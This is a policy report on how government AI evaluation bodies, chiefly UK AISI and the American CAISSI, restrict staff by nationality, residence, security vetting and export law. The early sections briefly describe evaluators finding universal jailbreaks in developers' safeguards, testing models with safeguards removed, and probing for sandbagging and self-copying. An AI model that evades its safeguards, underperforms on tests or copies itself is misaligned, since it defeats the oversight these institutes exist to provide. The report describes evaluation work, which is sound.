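# Nationality Restrictions and Security Vetting in Government AI Evaluation Bodies

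## What government AI evaluators do and what they are trusted with

Government AI evaluation bodies test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The two best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, a small American centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has changed its name twice. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

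Much of this testing happens before a model's public release, so testers handle material that companies and governments normally keep private. A government can control who does the work by admitting only its own citizens (a nationality restriction) or by checking each applicant's identity, history, finances and foreign ties (security vetting). Many do both. A government can also focus less on who the testers are and limit what each of them can access. How sensible each approach is depends on what the work involves.

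### How a government team tests a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can draft letters, answer questions on virology and, given software tools, carry out long computer tasks by itself, so nobody can infer its dangers from its intended use. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's involvement. Most of the leading American companies keep their weights secret and let customers send requests to the model and receive replies over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models.

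An evaluation begins with a concern, for instance that a model could help a person of modest skill break into a company's network. The team then designs tasks with outcomes it can check. It might build a practice network, hide a file in it, count how often the model reaches the file in fifty attempts, and compare the result with those of earlier models. Biology is harder to test this way because trying out a model's advice on a dangerous pathogen would be unsafe, so testers rely more on written questions and expert graders. UK AISI has test suites for cyber attacks, for chemistry and biology, and for alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director (Beaumont, 2025), also describes a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself, and experiments on how to detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

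In a July 2026 briefing, UK AISI cautioned that low-budget cyber tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (summarised in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and usually add filters around them. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that it gets past these defences, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any forbidden request. In 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Beaumont says it helped the companies fix the vulnerabilities.

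Safeguards interfere with the other tests, though. If a model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model knows the procedure and could reveal it to someone with a good jailbreak. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to its parent department (DSIT, 2026). The two counts are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations.

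### Why companies let the testers in

Neither the UK nor the US government can compel companies to share their models. UK AISI has no such legal power, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and would need legislation to get it. US access is governed by Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), under which developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

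Beaumont says developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. As a director he has an interest in saying so, but the vulnerabilities his staff found with OpenAI and Anthropic give his claim some support. The companies get their products attacked by skilled testers who have no rival product to sell. Governments also have knowledge that companies cannot get by hiring. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in the American tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Companies presumably also have a political motive, since a voluntary scheme that works weakens the case for a compulsory one.

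Companies that voluntarily give evaluators access to their models can also withhold it, and another government can press them to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days, and on 12 October the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that tests of the latest models were under way.

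Institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill affects every staffing decision. After one leak, however minor, an institute could lose access to that company's next model. A company that can refuse access altogether can also set conditions on which staff test its models.

### The two institutes

UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a change that DSIT (2025) called a reset. The institute's *About* page lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports a further £120 million, which the Chancellor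 announced in October 2026, but does not give the period it covers.

The institute is close to the intelligence world but not part of it. Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, before he became interim director. By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

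Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stayed inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, throughout.

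NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISSI also studies foreign AI systems and checks them for backdoors. This year it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, MeriTalk reports, though the centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

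CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, by the Associated Press's figures. That is a serious handicap if informative tests are expensive. The American effort is somewhat larger than this budget suggests, because CAISSI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies, and works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The people who see a company's model may therefore include officials whom CAISSI did not hire, and a rule about CAISSI's own recruits would not apply to them.

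The centre has had no permanent leader since July 2026. In April the government hired a director and dismissed the appointee within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House, and that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The Associated Press found in November that the White House connection was still informal and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, while others expect that being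 nearer the president will bring it money. Anyone drafting an access rule for CAISSI also has difficulty knowing who must sign it.

### What an evaluator may see

Evaluators are most often trusted with access to an unreleased model through an interface. They can query the model and keep its answers but cannot copy the model itself. A disloyal tester could tell a rival company or a foreign government what the model can do, and could misuse it until somebody cut off the account. This knowledge loses value as open-weight models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills within a year. That limits the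 harm from a disloyal tester somewhat, but the measurement covers only cyber tasks, and a few weeks of access can be enough to do damage.

A model version with its safeguards removed is more dangerous if its login leaks, because anyone who has it can make requests that the public model would refuse.

Model weights would be the worst thing to lose, because a thief who copied them would have the model for good and its maker could not switch it off. They are also probably the thing a government evaluator is least likely to lose. Neither NIST's announcement nor UK AISI's description of its access mentions closed-model weights among the things companies hand over, and the tests described above can mostly run without them. Evaluators do hold the weights of open-weight models, but anyone can get those. People who argue for a strict staffing rule because weights could be stolen therefore need to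 show that the staff in question would ever have closed-model weights.

Test material is different because the institute makes or holds it itself. Scoring a model's answers to dangerous biology questions requires knowing the right answers, so a good answer key contains the very knowledge the test is meant to guard. Cyber tests can involve working attack code. A leak can also make a test worthless, because if the questions end up in the text used to train later models, those models may score well from memory.

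The value of a method for defeating safeguards depends on how quickly the developer can fix the weakness. A universal jailbreak for a model with millions of users is extremely useful to a criminal when it is first discovered, but of little use once the developer has fixed the weakness, unless it also works on another company's model.

Evaluators are also trusted with company secrets. UK AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' development approaches, and Beaumont describes a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data. Staff may learn how a company trains or protects its models, and when it plans to release the next one. Much of this would be of more interest to a competitor than to a terrorist.

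Finally, some evaluators see classified threat information, such as what a particular state's hackers can already do without a model's help. Without this information, a tester may find that a model can do something alarming but not know whether it matters. If the information leaks, the government that collected it may lose the source.

The table below pairs jobs with items by inference from the work that the two institutes describe. A real post will often span two rows.

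| Job | What it needs | What a loss would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a closed model can do before release | The unreleased model through an interface, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Advance knowledge for rivals; misuse until the account closes; the company's trust |
| Writing biological, chemical and cyber tests | Hazardous questions with their answers; attack code | Help to attackers that nobody can take back; a spoiled test |
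| Attacking safeguards | Methods that defeat them | Misuse of models already in public use, until the developer repairs them |
| Research on the inner workings of a closed model | Model weights (rarely, if ever) | Permanent loss of control over the model |
| Advising developers and managing agreements | Company secrets | Commercial harm; an end to voluntary access |
| Relating test results to known threats | Classified threat information | Exposure of intelligence sources |
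| Testing open-weight models on ordinary tasks; building general test software | Mostly public material | Little |

The work in the last row is substantial. UK AISI gives away much of its software, including Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. An engineer could spend a career on such tools without handling anything valuable to a foreign government.

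### Five tools that are easy to confuse

A nationality restriction here means a rule that admits or excludes people by citizenship, regardless of what is known about them individually. Checking a passport settles most cases in a minute, but it provides no way to distinguish a loyal citizen from one who is angry or in debt.

A residence requirement sets a minimum number of years that a person must have lived in the country. Governments impose it because they can check police, employment and financial records at home much more easily than abroad, and from some countries they can get no records they would trust. The requirement affects citizens who have lived overseas as well as newly arrived foreigners.

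Security vetting assesses the individual. It takes longer and costs more than checking nationality or residence, and the judgement it produces can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists nationality rules and vetting levels under separate headings, and ties the required years of residence to the vetting level. This layout is helpful because a person can meet one of the three requirements without meeting the others.

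Someone who says a job needs "security checks" could mean a nationality restriction, a residence requirement, or vetting without either, and these can produce different outcomes. Suppose two people apply to write cyber tests. One is a citizen who has spent the past fifteen years abroad. The other is a foreign national who came to the country to study and has lived there for the twelve years since. A nationality restriction admits the citizen and bars the foreign national, while a ten-year residence requirement does the reverse. Vetting without either rule might pass both, or might reject the citizen because there is no record to examine.

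Once an official classifies a finding or benchmark, only people with the right clearance may read it. For example, Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury, together with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and setting the threshold above which the voluntary framework covers them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the secrecy may limit transparency and that it leaves the government some room to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. American clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, so classifying a test in practice usually bars noncitizens from working on it, even if nobody intended that.

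Technical limits on access are the last of the five. Testers use the model through an interface without receiving its weights, the system logs every request, hazardous questions stay on a machine with no outside connection, and each account can reach only the material its owner's current task requires. These limits apply equally to citizens and foreigners. Unlike rules about people, they also reduce the harm when a trustworthy employee loses a password or clicks on a malicious link. However, they may frustrate skilled researchers, and some work, such as devising new jailbreaks, produces the same material the limits are meant to contain.

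The tools can partly substitute for one another, and most of the practical choices involve choosing between them. A government worried that a foreign national might copy a model's weights could bar foreign nationals, or it could prevent all staff from copying the weights, which would remove that worry and let foreign researchers stay. The second option is much weaker for classified intelligence about a hostile state, because the harm comes from what a person knows, and a system cannot make anyone forget. Whoever sets or judges a rule therefore has to ask, for each row of the table, which tool suits the job, how much theft or leakage it would prevent, and how much it would reduce applications, published science and other governments' confidence.

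## Who may work at each evaluation body today

CAISSI employs only American citizens. UK AISI employs people of almost any nationality in its technical jobs, but sensitive posts also need security vetting, which in practice requires some years of residence in Britain. The two institutes do similar work, so much of the difference comes from their governments' employment laws.

### CAISSI's citizenship rule

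CAISI states on its careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, that employment there "requires U.S. citizenship". The requirement covers all six of its teams, from those that test models for cyber and biological dangers to the one that manages partnerships with companies and universities. None of the six was hiring at the time.

In December 2025 CAISI (now CAISSI) advertised for a research scientist to study how AI systems perform in workplaces and other real settings. The notice, CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs*, required citizenship for this job too. The scientist would mostly have examined systems already in use and helped to write papers and guidelines, and a leak from such a post would probably do little harm. CAISSI's citizenship rule therefore does not depend on what the employee would see.

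The rule comes from general federal law. Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, which agencies fill through open, merit-based competition. Until 1976 the Civil Service Commission, which ran that system, barred noncitizens by its own regulation. The Supreme Court struck the regulation down that year in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, because the government defended it on foreign policy grounds and the Commission had no responsibility for foreign policy. The justices left open whether the President or Congress could impose the same bar. President Ford did so within months in Executive Order 11935, which admits only citizens and "nationals" (chiefly people from American Samoa), with exceptions in specific cases where the efficiency of the service requires them.

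Congress also bars agencies from paying most noncitizens who work in the continental United States, through a clause it has long repeated in its yearly spending laws. The clause exempts several groups, including permanent residents seeking citizenship and nationals of countries allied with the United States in a current defence effort.

Federal law allows NIST to appoint a small number of technical experts outside the ordinary hiring system, and NIST could probably use that power to hire a British engineer or a permanent resident seeking citizenship. CAISSI does not mention this possibility to applicants. Officials could apparently loosen the rule for a few specialists without a new statute.

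### American background checks and clearances

A citizen with a job offer still has to pass a background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most of these for the federal government, and it investigates more thoroughly when someone in the post could do more damage. For a low-risk job, investigators check identity, criminal records, education and past employment. For a sensitive job, they also examine finances and foreign contacts and interview people who know the applicant.

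Passing the investigation makes a person fit for the job but does not entitle them to read classified material. Reading it requires a clearance at one of three levels, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which correspond to how badly a leak would harm national security. Material that could reveal intelligence sources requires a further approval.

The rule that clearances go to citizens comes from Executive Order 12968 of 1995, which allows one exception. An agency may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. The information must be something the United States would release to the person's government, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. These conditions might admit a British cyber specialist but would almost certainly exclude a Chinese one.

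CAISSI does not list a clearance among its general conditions of employment, but staff who test models in classified environments need one.

In June 2026 the clearance agency claimed that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One of its officials described software that makes many small decisions and then passes the result to a person. This is the agency's account of its own tools. Faster processing also does not remove the delay when a foreign employer or police force is slow to reply, so applicants can't count on a same-day answer.

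### Outsiders who work with CAISSI

Contractors, fellows, guest researchers and the staff of partner companies are not CAISSI employees, so neither the 1976 executive order nor CAISSI's statement about employment covers them, though other rules may. A contractor who handles classified material needs a clearance, which nearly always requires citizenship. For unclassified work, an agency can include a nationality condition in the contract. NIST has hosted foreign guest researchers for decades, subject to its own security reviews, but it tightened its limits on them in 2026.

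CAISSI's careers page contains no general rule for outsiders. The centre says that work is in person but that "some forms of engagement" may allow other arrangements. The page also lists a National Academies research associateship programme, which takes applications in February and August and places scientists with the Applied Systems team. The programme is unlikely to help foreign nationals, because NIST has traditionally reserved its places in it for US citizens.

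Partner companies are the bigger gap. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI models, has worked with the centre under a cooperative research agreement since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The government chose chemistry, and Scale has offered to do the same for any other field officials care about.

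Private-sector employees wrote DualChem and handled the kind of hazardous material that makes test-writing a sensitive job. FedScoop mentions no nationality condition on Scale's staff, though the agreement or the company's own policy may contain one, and export law applies to the company in any case. But CAISSI's citizenship rule by itself does not stop a foreign national from writing questions that CAISSI will use. If the rule is meant to protect dangerous test material, it has to cover the people who write that material, whoever employs them.

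### What two bills would change

Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would give the centre a statutory basis. Neither bill's provisions on the centre and its hiring include a citizenship rule.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would raise the number of technical experts whom NIST may hire outside the normal system from 15 to 30 and extend that power to the end of 2035. It defines "temporary fellows" as contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Each fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow will not do work reserved for government officials. Inspectors general would count the fellows every year and report to Congress on what they do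 and who pays them, but the bill does not list nationality among the things to record.

S. 3952's country restrictions apply mostly to organisations. An entity under the control or influence of the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean government could not use the centre's resources. Material that a company gives the centre in confidence would stay between the two, which would limit how many officials elsewhere in government could see it. The bill also sets up prize competitions, in which individual winners must be citizens or permanent residents. A permanent resident could therefore win a prize while being ineligible for a job at CAISSI.

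The House bill, H.R. 9363, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 experts for the centre without regard to the usual laws on appointment and pay. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's present budget. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would also let the director arrange "talent exchanges" with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. An evaluator from UK AISI could then spend time at the American centre while remaining on the British payroll, so a rule on whom the centre may employ would not necessarily keep that person out. The commerce secretary would have to report the centre's staffing gaps to Congress each year.

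Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Nationality at UK AISI

UK AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The institute does not name the exceptions. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (British permanent residence) or settled status under the scheme for EU citizens.

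Under this division, an Indian or Nigerian citizen with permission to work can take an administrative job at the institute, but an American generally cannot without first settling in Britain. The same American could, however, be hired to test an unreleased model, which is far more sensitive work. The Commonwealth rule comes from the old legal category of British subject and is a poor guide to security risk.

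British departments can take on foreign specialists in more than one way. Under the UK government's (2024) policy on baseline checks, the nationality rules apply only to civil servants, not to people a department engages on other terms. The Aliens' Employment Act 1955 also lets a minister certify a foreign national for a civil post if the person has exceptional qualifications or no suitable British candidate exists. UK AISI does not tell applicants which route it uses. In its standing invitation to cyber specialists, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the institute says it "may be able" to offer roles to people of any nationality and encourages them to apply, a slightly weaker promise than the one on its careers page.

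A separate exemption lets UK AISI hire quickly by skipping the fair and open competition normally required for civil service jobs. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission agreed to a pilot in which the institute could appoint a limited number of specialists this way, provided that it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on the results. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes the pilot as a success, and the Commission has since offered the arrangement to other organisations. The exemption does not waive any security check.

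### The four British checks

Every recruit must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a pre-employment check, not a security clearance. The clearances above it are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). The table combines the clearance rules in the UK government's *National security vetting* guidance with the residence periods British departments quote to applicants.

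| Check | What it opens | What officials examine | Residence usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Ordinary official material; SECRET material only by exception and under supervision | Identity, right to work, at least three years of employment or study, unspent convictions | No fixed minimum; extra documents after six months abroad in the past three years |
| CTC | Work near public figures at risk, at sites at risk, or with information useful to terrorists | All of the above, a questionnaire, spent convictions, records of the Security Service (MI5) | Two or three years |
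| SC | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | All of the above, credit and financial history | Five years in job adverts; two or more on UK AISI's careers page |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | All of the above, a full review of finances, a long interview, interviews with referees | Ten years |

The employer carries out the baseline check after a candidate accepts a provisional offer. British police databases do not hold foreign criminal records, so someone who has lived overseas has to supply other evidence, such as a police certificate from the country concerned or references from an employer there. If the evidence is thin, the department may still take the person on and manage the risk. The UK government gives limited residence in Britain as an example of such a case.

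The department that wants the person sponsors the clearance, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, carries out the checks. UKSV staff ask about nationality and overseas connections, particularly with countries that have difficult relations with Britain, and treat the answers as one part of a judgement about the individual. UKSV's *Vetting explained* says that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". A Developed Vetting (DV) interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, friends, travel, money, health, drink and drugs. According to the UK government's *DV* guidance for applicants, a clearance may come with restrictions, or with an interim review of a particular concern after 18 months to two years.

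Officials must review CTC and SC clearances at least every ten years and DV every seven, with shorter periods for some contractors.

Most of UK AISI's technical staff may never need the higher levels. For its cyber team, which tests models before release, the institute requires the baseline check and has a "strong preference" for people eligible for CTC. It names a higher level only in adverts for posts that need one. The government designed CTC to guard against terrorism, and the check does not cover a person's finances. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) notes that CTC is not meant for managing access to sensitive information. An evaluator with CTC may therefore be testing an unreleased model although nobody has checked them for debts, a common way for a foreign intelligence service to put pressure on someone. The institute must be relying on interviews, supervision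 and technical limits to cover much of that risk.

### How many years of residence

UK AISI gives applicants two different residence periods for SC clearance. Its careers page says that CTC and SC usually require two or more years of recent residence in Britain, and DV ten or more. But its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a post that required SC, says applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. For more detail, the advert refers them to the government's guidance on clearance levels, which gives no residence periods.

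The Cabinet Office's general policy gives only a range of three to ten years of UK residence, depending on the clearance level, and adds that a lack of residence is not necessarily a bar. In its *National Security Vetting Manager* job notice, DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, asks for five continuous years for SC and ten for DV, counted back from the start of vetting. It also encourages people who have spent more than six months of that time abroad to apply, and says it will assess them case by case.

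All these sources give ten years for DV. For SC, five years is the safer figure to plan around, because both the institute and its department use it when they fill posts. Someone with two to five years should ask the recruiter before preparing an application. Anyone drafting a similar rule could avoid this confusion by publishing one number and the grounds for exceptions in a single place.

### Waiting, and being refused

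Baseline checks take weeks or less and DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. A parliamentary committee complained in 2023 of "unacceptable delays", though performance has improved since. UKSV gives no fixed timescale and warns applicants not to leave their current jobs until clearance arrives. Even a baseline check of a couple of weeks takes longer than the one-week hiring the institute described to its regulator, and a researcher with a rival offer may not wait half a year for DV. Departments can shorten the wait by appointing someone conditionally during vetting, if they judge the risk acceptable.

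A job applicant who is refused clearance has little recourse. Existing employees and contractors can appeal inside their department and then to an independent panel. The 2018 policy does not let job applicants appeal, and later guidance, UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, excludes applicants who have no job offer. Officials need not explain a refusal if the explanation would harm national security. Applicants who suspect discrimination can go to an employment tribunal, but they may not know the reason for the decision. A foreign researcher who moves to London on a conditional offer therefore risks being refused clearance after the move.

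### The European Union's wider passport rule

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so EU staff law governs its hiring. Officials, temporary staff and contract staff must be nationals of one of the 27 member states unless the appointing authority grants an exception. Living in the EU, even for many years, does not meet this requirement. Like CAISI, the office restricts hiring by nationality, but it can recruit from a larger population. A government that insists on a nationality requirement could similarly admit citizens of a named group of allies.

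### Five applicants at two institutes

Suppose that five equally skilled people apply for a technical job at each institute. "Citizen" means American at CAISSI and British at UK AISI.

The first applicant is a citizen who came home last month after fifteen years abroad. The second is a Brazilian permanent resident who has lived in the country for six years. The third, the allied applicant, is a Briton in the United States or an American in Britain, with a work visa and four years' residence. The fourth is a Chinese citizen with three years' residence. The fifth was born in the country and has always lived there, but also holds a Russian passport through a parent.

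| Applicant | CAISSI, any job | UK AISI, technical job with baseline check | UK AISI, technical job that needs SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen back after fifteen years | Passes the citizenship gate; a slower investigation | Passes with foreign police and work records; too little residence for the CTC that the institute prefers | Normally stopped: five years short |
| Permanent resident, six years | Stopped at citizenship | Passes | Goes forward to vetting |
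| Allied citizen on a visa, four years | Stopped at citizenship | Passes, with a sponsored visa | Normally stopped: one year short |
| Chinese citizen, three years | Stopped at citizenship | Passes unless the institute's unnamed exceptions include China | Normally stopped: two years short |
| Dual national | Passes the citizenship gate | Passes | Goes forward to vetting |

CAISSI rejects three of the five applicants before assessing their skills or reliability. Its rule excludes the Briton and the Chinese citizen alike, although the American government shares intelligence with Britain and regards China as an adversary. The returning citizen and the dual national go on to the background investigation.

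UK AISI's published rules do not bar anyone from an ordinary technical job because of nationality. If the job requires SC clearance, the returning Briton, the American and the Chinese citizen would normally fail the residence requirement, though officials might make an exception for the Briton if they can obtain good records from abroad. For a non-technical job, the Brazilian qualifies through permanent residence, but the American and the Chinese citizen fail the civil service nationality rules unless they meet one of the less common criteria.

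Only the dual national meets the preliminary requirements for every job in the table, and is also the only applicant with citizenship of both the hiring country and a hostile state. Because this applicant passes the citizenship and residence tests, only an individual examination would explore the Russian connection. A second nationality does not automatically disqualify someone from a clearance in either country. Vetting officers would ask about relatives, travel and money, though they might never do so for a British post that requires only the baseline check. They might then grant the clearance, refuse it or, in Britain, attach restrictions.

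The people these rules exclude also face very different waits. In Britain, the Chinese citizen would reach five years' residence in two more years and could then ask for SC, but might not get it. In the United States, the same person would first need permanent residence and then, usually, five years as a permanent resident before applying for citizenship. In the meantime, CAISI's rule would not prevent a company such as Scale AI from hiring that person to help write the government's tests.

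## How export law restricts access by nationality

Scale AI could hire the Chinese citizen in that last example, but it might need a federal licence before showing that person some of its work. Under the deemed-export rule, American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule binds companies, universities and contractors regardless of their hiring policies. In June 2026 the government used the same body of law to bar every foreign national from two new AI models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for everyone.

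### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Like CAISSI, BIS is part of the Commerce Department. The State Department runs a separate, stricter system for weapons.

Before an engineer at an American company explains a piece of work to a colleague on a visa, the company has to find out whether BIS controls the information. BIS keeps a list on which every entry has a five-character code. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning information required to develop, produce or use something. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or preventing the spread of missiles, and a chart lists the countries for which each reason requires a licence. Information that falls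 under the regulations but matches no entry usually needs no licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or to certain military and weapons users.

Only technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be deemed exports. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable version, so a foreign colleague in the United States may run a controlled program without that counting as an export.

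The company then has to decide whether the colleague would receive a "release" of the technology. A release happens when a foreign national inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it through speech or writing. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* So a colleague does not receive a release of a controlled document just because their badge opens the room where it is kept.

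The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian citizen later becomes a permanent resident of Canada, the company checks the chart for Canada. The State Department's weapons rules are stricter because they count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship.

American citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee or asylum status in the United States are exempt from these restrictions. Of the five applicants at CAISSI in the previous section, only the Briton and the Chinese citizen are foreign nationals under export law. The Brazilian permanent resident and the American with a Russian passport could lawfully see the same technology as someone with only American citizenship. CAISSI's citizenship rule is therefore considerably stricter than export law requires.

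### Applying for a licence

The employer applies through a BIS website, and there is no fee. The application describes the technology, explains why the colleague needs it, includes the colleague's CV and immigration details, and sets out how the employer will prevent access to anything the licence does not cover. BIS usually consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. A 1995 executive order gives those departments 30 days to respond and requires the government to decide the case or refer it to the President within 90 days, though the count pauses whenever BIS asks the applicant for more information. Employers must consider the licence early anyway, because the petition for the common skilled-worker visas requires them to certify whether the job will need one.

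Commerce's annual reports for the early 2020s show roughly 40,000 export applications of all kinds a year. BIS approved between 80 and 90 per cent, refused a few per cent, and returned the rest without a decision. The average case took about five or six weeks, and applications involving China took longer and failed more often. Deemed exports account for on the order of a thousand applications a year, and Chinese nationals have long been the largest group. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled during turmoil at the bureau, so the average wait may now be longer.

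The approval rate is a poor measure of how lenient BIS is, because few employers spend weeks on an application they expect to be denied. The waiting time matters more to evaluators, because the voluntary pre-release window lasts 30 days at most. If an evaluator applied for a colleague's licence on the day the model arrived, the decision would probably come after the test was over. An institute that wants foreign nationals to do this work would need either licences that cover a type of technology in advance or material that requires no licence.

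### Published material and fundamental research

Published technology and software need no export license because they fall almost entirely outside the regulations, though some encryption software is an exception. Technology and software count as published if the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Journal articles, public websites, library books and talks at open conferences all qualify, and so does a manuscript that an author submits to a journal in the hope of publication.

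The regulations also exclude information that arises from fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft to remove confidential information it supplied, but generally not if the sponsor can stop publication for other reasons. The exclusion covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a laboratory a controlled design to study, the design remains controlled, and a foreign student may need a licence to see it even if the resulting paper will be public.

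This exclusion follows a policy that President Reagan set in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Officials had feared for some years that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open American laboratories. In 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it opened. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any result it needed to control for national security. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

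The directive applies only to federal agencies and the research they fund, and it allows statutory restrictions, including export controls. It also treats results as either secret or open, but much AI evaluation is neither. A test of an unreleased model is usually unclassified, but the tester has promised the developer confidentiality, and publishing a description of a working jailbreak would be unwise. CAISSI would have particular trouble using the exclusion because it has stopped publishing its research. UK AISI's open software for running evaluations, by contrast, is published, so American law does not stop foreign nationals from working on it.

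### British and European law

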